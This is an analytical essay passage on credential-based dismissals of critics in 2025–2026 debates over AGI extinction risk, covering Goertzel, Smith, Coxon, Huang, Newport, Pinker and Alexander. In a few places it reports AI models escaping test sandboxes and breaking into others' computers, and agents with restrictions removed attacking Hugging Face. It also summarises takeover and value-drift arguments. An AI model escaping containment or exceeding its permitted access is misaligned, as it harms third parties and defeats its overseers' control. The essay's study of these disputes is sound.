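| Sheep after Chernobyl | Farmers knew how their sheep would behave in fenced plots | They had no forecast of their own at the start |
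| AIDS drug trials | Activists saw that strict rules were driving patients to cheat | Some underestimated how much they would need clean data |
| The collider | Critics noticed overstated assurances and a lack of independence | Rössler predicted a disaster from physics that specialists rejected |

In these cases, outsiders did best when they knew the place or the people involved, asked about procedure, or spent years learning the subject. Their worst prediction was Rössler's, which depended on a physical mechanism. This fits the earlier grouping of criticisms by the knowledge they require.

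But the ministry's caesium forecast also depended on a physical mechanism, and it was badly wrong even though experts made it. The Welsh landowners did far better with a claim about soil. Predicting nature is hard for everyone, and outsiders are mainly at a disadvantage because they have fewer ways to catch a mistake before announcing the result.

Critics who asked about procedure weren't guaranteed a hearing either. The collider's critics raised fair questions about independence, but no court had to answer them. In Cambridge, the council could stop the research until someone answered the critics' questions, and AIDS researchers couldn't run trials without patients. The farmers were right about the fences, but they had little power over the ministry and didn't stop the trial. Some of the apparent difference in the quality of criticism may therefore reflect how easily the experts could ignore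 it.

Four cases are also very few, and these are famous partly because they make good stories. Sociologists who study what laypeople know have more reason to write about outsiders who were right, such as the sheep farmers who knew better than a ministry, than about outsiders who were wrong. The strongest opponents of genetically modified food, who tended to overrate their own understanding, belong in the record too.

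Published cases could overstate how often outsiders are right. Suppose outsiders were right in 20 of 200 disputes with experts, and scholars wrote up 10 of those 20 but only 9 of the other 180. Readers would then see outsiders winning 10 of 19 disputes, more than half, when they actually won a tenth. To find the true rate, researchers would have to collect objections as people made them, including those nobody answered, and check them all twenty years later.

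## How has the argument been used in disputes over AGI?

Nobody can tell yet who is right in the disputes over AGI, because AGI doesn't exist. But readers can already check whether someone who dismissed a critic also answered the critic's argument. They can also check who the critic was, and a surprising number of the dismissed critics had built AI systems themselves.

### "You have not built it"

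In July 2017, Rodney Brooks complained that the people warning about AI didn't work in it. That same month, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, called people who drum up doomsday scenarios "pretty irresponsible". Elon Musk answered on Twitter that he had talked to Zuckerberg about this, and that Zuckerberg's "understanding of the subject is limited". This time it was Musk, who was worried about AI, who used the disqualification argument. Both men employed AI researchers but weren't researchers themselves, and neither remark gave a reason to think AI safe or dangerous.

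Ben Goertzel has a much better claim to be a builder. He was trying to build AGI at his own company by 2000, and in 2005 he published a book that helped spread the term "AGI". In 2025 he answered Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, where he contrasts his "decades actually working on AGI systems" with Yudkowsky's record of mostly warning about them.

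The difference in experience between Goertzel and Yudkowsky is smaller than it sounds. Goertzel recalls that Yudkowsky was designing a programming language for creating AGI in 2000, and that he himself later worked as head of research at Yudkowsky's institute. Goertzel's decades of experience are also with systems that fell short of AGI, since nobody has built one that didn't. He thinks that large language models will never grow into AGI, so he is building a system called Hyperon on different principles. His work is therefore somewhat removed from the models that most people now worry about.

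None of this matters much, because Goertzel also gives arguments. He grants that "we cannot know with certainty that AGI won't lead to human extinction," but rejects the inference that it almost certainly will. Yudkowsky and Soares have not admitted ignorance, as is plain from the title of their book. Goertzel accuses them of knowing less than they claim, which is a fairer complaint than that they have never built anything.

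Goertzel's best argument concerns an old claim that a mind chosen at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not care about people. He agrees, but points out that developers won't choose one at random. They will start from some version of human values and give the machine the job of serving people, so we can infer little about the mind they will build from the odds for a random one.

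In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares answer the objection that the argument assumes an AI with a random mind. They argue that developers can't put values into a modern AI directly. Developers instead reward it for behaving well, and the values it forms may differ from the ones they wanted. Similarly, people evolved a taste for sweet things because sugar provides energy, but later invented sweeteners with no calories. On this view, a machine that starts out close to human values can still end up wanting something else.

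Goertzel says that the book treats beneficial AGI as impossible, but a reader who commented on the essay pointed out that the book's claim covers only superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) built with something like current technology, which might not include Hyperon. Goertzel's view that current methods won't reach AGI is also compatible with Yudkowsky and Soares's view that those methods would kill everyone if they went far enough.

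Some of Goertzel's other arguments are weaker. He suggests that intelligence and kindness tend to go together, since mammals are more intelligent and more compassionate than reptiles, and humans extend compassion further than other mammals do. But mammals have to look after their young, and machines have no such history. Humans have also driven many species to extinction despite their compassion. Goertzel finds it hopeful that training can influence how language models behave, but Jack Lindsey has remarked that alignment training "often generalizes poorly".

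He also warns that frightening people could push AI development underground or hand control of it to a small elite. Anyone could assess that argument, and it would be just as good if a graduate student had written it. His experience would matter more for his claim that a self-improving intelligence would "naturally tend toward complexity, nuance, and relational adaptability", because readers have to take that claim mostly on trust. But he has never observed such a machine either.

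### "I don't know, but"

Noah Smith, an economist who writes the blog Noahpinion, objects to the same book while admitting ignorance. Smith (2025), in *My thoughts on AI safety*, begins by saying he doesn't work in AI, and that what a superintelligent machine would do seems "utterly unknowable". He compares the question to ants wondering, five million years ago, what humans would do to their anthills. He knows of no law of the universe that proves AI won't kill everyone. Even so, he says he is "not very afraid" of it, and his instinct is to see how far technology can take us.

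Smith's admission weakens some of these claims more than others. It doesn't affect his statement that he knows of no law ruling out disaster, since that is about his own knowledge. Most of his objection to stopping is also unaffected, because it requires no knowledge of AI. He argues that people can imagine an unforeseen catastrophe for almost any technology, and that a species too frightened to risk one would still be hunting and gathering. But this is an objection to the rule "never build anything that might kill everyone", which Yudkowsky and Soares don't need, because they say that AI would kill everyone, not just that it might. Smith's examples also include nuclear weapons, which governments guard closely because of what they might do.

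His preference for exploring over stagnating is a value judgment, so ignorance of AI doesn't undermine it. But most people who share that preference would want to know the odds before acting on it.

Smith's claim that he is "not very afraid" is his weakest. If the question is unknowable, listeners can learn very little from his feeling about the answer, and they should look at the reasons he offers for it. He reports that some AI safety researchers at a Christmas party found his ideas novel and interesting. That is good evidence that someone who doesn't work on AI can contribute to the subject, though it doesn't mean they agreed with him.

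The ant analogy doesn't support his argument much either. The ants' ignorance would have given them no reason to relax, and people later paved over many anthills, usually without noticing.

Someone building the technology made a similar admission in September 2026 but leaned the other way. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) quotes Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, who was wondering for the first time whether things were moving too fast. "I'm honestly not sure," Clark wrote. It would be absurd to tell Clark to learn how language models work. Clark also hadn't claimed that the pace was too fast, so there is no claim to withdraw. The admission is mildly useful evidence against the view that the people closest to the work know the pace is safe.

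Smith and Clark were both unsure about the future, so their ignorance can't explain why Smith wanted to press on while Clark had begun to doubt the pace. Smith's inclination came from his values and the history of other inventions, so arguments against his position should address those.

### Four months at Anthropic

In March 2026 Soares gave an interview for the podcast episode *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). Six months later, on September 8, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the company and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to the Associated Press's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

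*I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes Coxon as saying that he had spent three years at the two companies working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Brooks's complaint about people who don't work in AI could not apply to him, so his critics needed a different objection.

The journalist Karl Bode used the argument in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* (2026). He described a 27-year-old who had worked at Anthropic "for all of four months", and said that claims of AI doom came from people without the "experience, wisdom, or credentials" to make them. He described Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, only as "another 29-year-old Anthropic researcher".

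Four months is accurate for Anthropic, but how much it matters depends on which of Coxon's claims is in question:

| Coxon's claim | What it depends on | What his short stay takes away |
|---|---|---|
| People building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade | What his colleagues said to him | Little, since he had colleagues at two companies |
| Companies that have to race will cut corners | An argument about incentives | Nothing |
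| Neither company is acting responsibly | What he saw, and what counts as responsible | A fair amount, where Anthropic is concerned |
| AI systems will soon be able to "hack anything" | A forecast from recent progress | Little, since he had followed that progress for three years |

Coxon limited the third claim himself by admitting that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, though he worried that it would (Mills 2026, in *Scoop*). That admission weakens his case more than his age does. Someone who calls a company irresponsible without having seen it compromise safety must think that joining the race is irresponsible in itself. Coxon may well think so, but listeners can judge that without his testimony.

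Coxon's colleagues agreed with his first claim. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger called him correct and said that Anthropic had no plan yet. According to paddo, Dario Amodei, who runs the company, agreed with Coxon far more than he disagreed, though he intended to go on developing AI. This is strong evidence about what people at Anthropic believe, but much weaker evidence that they are right, since they may have picked up the belief from one another.

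Bode did point out that AI researchers aren't sociologists, anthropologists or historians. That is a reasonable objection to an engineer who predicts the fate of humanity, though it applies equally to a journalist. He also wrote that there was no evidence that software was about to gain full human awareness and kill people. But the posts that the Associated Press quotes are about what AI systems will be able to do, and a program doesn't need awareness to do something harmful, such as break into a power station.

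Listeners who think four months is too short can't settle the matter by seniority, because the most senior researchers disagree. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for the research behind modern AI. Hinton and Bengio both signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction. Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that LeCun has "zero concerns" about it and called Amodei "deluded". Anyone who defers to eminence therefore still has to choose between experts, as Goldman's novice did.

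LeCun did answer one piece of evidence. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, LeCun blamed leaky "sandboxes", the sealed-off systems in which companies run such tests. This reply addresses the evidence and may well be true. But while a leak explains how the models got out, it doesn't explain why they then broke into other people's computers, or show whether a tighter sandbox would hold a more capable model.

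### From knowledge to motive

When critics know the subject, people who dismiss them tend to question their motives rather than their knowledge. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep learning team, did this openly in *The Psychology of AI Doom* (2025), where he tried to explain why some people "who are knowledgeable in AI" warn of human extinction. One reason he gave was money. He wrote that some companies had pushed governments to regulate their competitors heavily, and that a few entrepreneurs had used the supposed dangers of their technology to interest investors.

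Jensen Huang of Nvidia went further in September 2026. He gave a 0% chance that the world would end in 2030 and said that warnings from the people building AI made no sense to him, "so they must be doing it for ulterior reasons". He then added, "I don't know what their motives are", so he was admitting ignorance too. He had inferred a hidden motive because he could not see an honest one. The builders say they give these warnings because they think the danger is real, so Huang's inference works only if he already knows that the danger isn't real.

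Huang suggested that AI companies' motive for the warning was to escape existing laws, while Ng thought they wanted more laws, to burden their rivals. A company could want both, but two opposite motives for the same warning are a reason to suspect that at least one accuser is guessing.

Hong also reports that Huang considers concerns about AI safety legitimate and thinks companies should put more engineers to work on them. This is sensible advice, but it seems to conflict with his estimate that the greatest danger has no chance of happening, which he didn't explain. He may have had lesser dangers in mind.

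Scott Alexander (2026) answers the charge about motives in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* by citing a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented work at major AI conferences. Most were academics with no ties to a company. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72% wanted more priority for safety research. Alexander adds that the heads of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote.

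The second point is stronger. A person can't have invented a warning to raise the price of shares that didn't exist yet, although a sincere belief can become convenient later. The survey shows that the worry extends well beyond the companies. But it combines extinction with a loss of power that people might survive, so we can't tell from it how many of the researchers expect everyone to die. Academics who study AI may also like to think that their subject is important.

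People who warn about AI have been accused of running a paid campaign, and Johnston (2026) concludes in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that the accusation fits their accusers just as well. Johnston used keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 tweets attacking people who warn about AI, then sorted them into nine lines of attack. These included calling effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money) a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", and arguing that existing liability laws make regulation unnecessary. Each line spiked after Coxon resigned, and many of the busiest accounts had links to the AI industry or the White House.

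He may be right, but he found the accounts by searching for the attacks, so his count can't show what share of sceptics have a financial interest. Some of the busiest accounts had no known ties to the industry. If both campaigns are suspect, listeners have reason to discount both, but doing so teaches them nothing about AI. The claim about liability laws is the one in Johnston's list worth answering, whoever is paying for it.

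In November 2026 a warning came from Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, whom none of the earlier objections fitted well. Levent Alpoge of Anthropic had just published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, that he worked out with the company's model Claude. Wang responded that it was "hard to imagine" people keeping control of AI that improves itself without limits, or of machines a thousand times smarter than they are. Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, reports that Wang also criticised the industry for "lazy thinking" that treats superintelligence as inevitable.

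Wang holds a senior post at a company that is trying to build the technology he fears, but his argument is still weak. Goertzel accused Yudkowsky of a "failure of imagination" for not seeing how AGI could go well, and a critic could say the same of Wang. A person's difficulty in imagining something is weak evidence, whatever their job. It is stronger evidence if they have looked hard for a way to keep control and failed to find one, and Wang's job gives him some chance to look.

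Nobody in this argument would pass every test that people have proposed for being heard:

| Speaker | View of the danger | Objection to his knowledge | Objection to his motives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | Could kill everyone | Only four months at Anthropic | Still owns a stake in OpenAI |
| Wang | People could lose control | Came to Meta from a company that prepares training data | Meta could gain if its rivals slowed down |
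| Huang | No chance of doom by 2030 | Nvidia's main business is chips, not AI models | Sells those chips to AI companies |
| LeCun | "Zero concerns" | Has left Meta, so can't see its newest models | Runs a new AI company |
| Bode | Unsubstantiated | Has never built an AI system | Asks his readers for subscriptions |

Coxon told Mills that he gave up his Anthropic equity by leaving two months before any of it would have vested. That makes it less likely that he was trying to promote the company, which removes one reason to distrust him. But it isn't evidence that AI is dangerous, since people also give up money for beliefs that turn out to be false.

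### Does a warning need a remedy?

Another way to dismiss a critic is to ask what she would do instead. Two days after Coxon resigned, Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, complained that Coxon had not answered the most essential question of what anyone was supposed to do about it. Stan (2026), in *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*, reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the complaint more broadly on October 3, saying, "This alarmism without solutions by some of the AI community, that's not leadership."

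Demanding that critics offer a remedy does not refute the claim that AI is dangerous. Locke would have recognised the demand, and the resident at the dam hearing can ask about large floods without designing a spillway. A danger is more worrying when nobody knows of a remedy, which is why Hubinger's statement that Anthropic had no plan yet is alarming.

A critic who calls a technology dangerous needs evidence of the danger, but one who asks the government to halt it also needs some reason to think that a halt would help and that its benefits would outweigh its drawbacks. Coxon's posts mostly made the first kind of claim, which people can believe without knowing what to do about the danger.

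Bessent was also talking about the people building AI, and his complaint is fairer when aimed at them. If the engineer told the hearing that the dam might drown everyone and then went back to building it, the residents would be entitled to ask for a plan. Bessent said that the people at the AI laboratories must accept responsibility for the risks. He replied, "Well, then they should slow down," when Axios asked him about executives who want regulation.

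Amodei, Musk and Sam Altman of OpenAI had already called in September for the industry to slow its most advanced work. But a company that slows down alone gives up a lot and removes only part of the danger. Suppose five companies are racing, and each has an independent 2% chance of causing a disaster. The chance that at least one does is about 9.6%. If one company stops, losing its business, and the others carry on as before, the chance falls to about 7.8%.

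Bessent understands this problem when the competitors are countries. In the same interview he said "We cannot lose our lead to the Chinese," which is roughly what each company says about the others. A rule that applied to all five companies would deal with the problem, but he echoed President Trump in rejecting new federal rules. He did have a modest remedy. The United States planned to propose a system for it and China to warn each other of serious AI incidents. Such a system would help only if somebody was willing to raise an alarm before knowing how to fix the problem.

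### When the doubters don't know either

Cal Newport, a computer scientist and author, thinks the danger the builders describe isn't coming, because they can't make the machine. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), written two days after Coxon resigned, he states flatly that Anthropic and OpenAI are not able to create superintelligent AI. "We have no idea how to create such machines," he writes, adding that nobody knows whether they are possible. If they are, he says, they are "many, many key technical innovations away".

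The last claim doesn't fit with the other two. If nobody has any idea how to build a superintelligence, nobody can count the missing innovations. There might be two or fifty, so it is hard to know that superintelligence is far off. Newport can still say that he sees no way to build one from here, which is a fair challenge to anyone who says there is a way.

People have also built things without knowing how they work, as Amodei has admitted about AI models. So "we have no idea how" is less of an obstacle in AI than in bridge-building, and this should worry people as much as it encourages them.

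The builders expect to reach AGI by having AI models program better versions of themselves, and Newport mostly dismisses this idea. He calls it a "trope" that futurists have been peddling since the 1960s, but its age doesn't make it wrong. He would have done better to cite evidence that this self-improvement had not started, such as the poor results of the AI agents that Kapoor and colleagues tested. Newport also says that people at the companies are "far too weird" to act reasonably, which has no bearing on what their models can do.

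Two months after the critic wrote, Alpoge published his and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The proof should make anyone cautious about declaring what language models will never be able to do. It doesn't refute the critic, since a machine can be excellent at mathematics and still fall well short of people in other areas.

His other main claim holds up better and doesn't depend on the first. He argues that OpenAI negligently caused that summer's attack on the AI company Hugging Face by giving agents dangerous features, removing their restrictions and running them with poor containment to do well on a hacking test. People can check this against the record of the test. The criticism would be serious even if superintelligence were impossible, and perhaps more serious if superintelligence is possible.

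*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) separates claims about where AI is heading from claims about how fast it will get there and how much it will change. A sceptic can accept the direction but dispute the speed. Steven Pinker, the cognitive psychologist, got into difficulty because he had also doubted the direction.

### Pinker and Alexander

Neither Pinker, a psychologist, nor Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, builds AI. Alexander helped write *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which a superintelligence exterminates humanity. Pinker had used a version of the disqualification argument in 2023. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes him as saying that discussions of the threat were "unmoored" from evolutionary biology, cognitive psychology, "real AI" and other sources of knowledge. Pinker knew the first two fields very well but wasn't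 an expert on AI.

In September 2026, Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, because such events reward zingers and depend on who is in the audience. He was right about that, and Goldman would have agreed. Pinker accepted that AI has real dangers but stood by his view that most doom scenarios are "preposterous". He also denied Alexander's accusation that he had spread personal attacks on people who worry about AI, such as the suggestion that their "unconventional lifestyles" made them untrustworthy. He wrote that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person.

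Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replied on October 6 with Pinker's old predictions. This is a better test than credentials or lifestyle, because it asks how often the man has been right about the subject. By Alexander's account, the record looks like this:

| Year | What Pinker doubted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | That AI would become much more intelligent than it was, around the time of GPT-2 | Each later generation of models was more capable |
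| 2022 | That larger models would stop failing at sums such as two trophies plus one | GPT-4 got such sums right |
| 2023 | That ChatGPT would "improve exponentially" | It improved very quickly, and the word "exponentially" depends on the measure |

The middle row is the clearest miss. Aaronson (2022), in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, writes that in the same discussion Pinker and several others were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. Alexander expected the blunders to go away as the models grew, and they did. By October 2026 he could add that an unreleased OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe how liquids and gases flow.

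The 2023 prediction is harder to judge. Pinker had noticed that the models of the day couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon. Later models no longer make that mistake. But suppose a model gets 40% of the questions on a test right, and its developers halve its errors every year. Its scores would be 40%, 70%, 85% and 92.5%. The errors shrink exponentially while the yearly gains in the score get smaller, so Pinker and Alexander could look at the same model and each feel vindicated.

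An opponent picked these three predictions, as Ben Garfinkel picked six of Yudkowsky's, and a full record might look better. They are still a good reason not to rely on Pinker's claims about what the next model won't be able to do. But they don't refute his argument that intelligence isn't a single quantity that can grow without limit. He wrote that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and has to learn about the world through observation and experiment.

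Alexander answered that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that if this trend continues, some later model will be more intelligent than people. He noted that different mental abilities tend to correlate in humans, and that researchers have found something similar in rats, primates and birds. Across generations of AI, too, the models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best forecasts.

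That last pattern shows less than Alexander wants, because newer models have had more of everything. Among schoolchildren, those with the biggest feet also know the most words, since both increase with age. The pattern does support his practical point that making models bigger and training them longer has improved many abilities at once. He also says there is no compelling reason to expect the improvement to stop just below human level. He may be right, but the lack of such a reason doesn't show that the limit is much higher.

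The recent successes also come from mathematics, where Pinker's argument is weakest. A mathematician doesn't need to run an experiment to find out whether a proof works, so a machine that thinks faster can make progress without waiting for one. Proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and solutions to Navier–Stokes therefore don't test Pinker's claim about the need for observation. If he is right, the limit should appear in subjects such as medicine, where somebody has to give the drug to patients and wait for the results.

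Alexander has put the chance that AI will kill everyone between one in five and one in three. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, quotes Pinker's description of such numbers as "moods with decimal points". Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar argument at greater length. Alexander's success in predicting more capable models gives his estimate some support, since a machine would have to be very capable to kill everyone. But it leaves open whether such a machine would have that goal or be able to achieve it.

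Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, a much longer reply published in late November, opens by holding Alexander to one of his own predictions. He points out that 2027, which *AI 2027* named as its most likely year, was about six weeks away. In the passage he quotes, though, the machine releases its biological weapons in mid-2030. *AI 2027* gave 2027 as a guess about when extremely capable AI would arrive, which readers can start checking soon, and its authors had said that their median estimates were somewhat later.

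Robbins observes that both men think AI is dangerous, want governments to regulate it and don't want to ban it. In his first letter, Pinker said that bets should be about verifiable predictions rather than about which speaker an audience prefers, a suggestion that could have helped them with their remaining disagreements. They could bet on whether, by an agreed date, AI will have greatly shortened the time it takes to test a new medicine in people. Pinker's argument suggests that it won't, and neither man would have to build an AI model to settle the bet.
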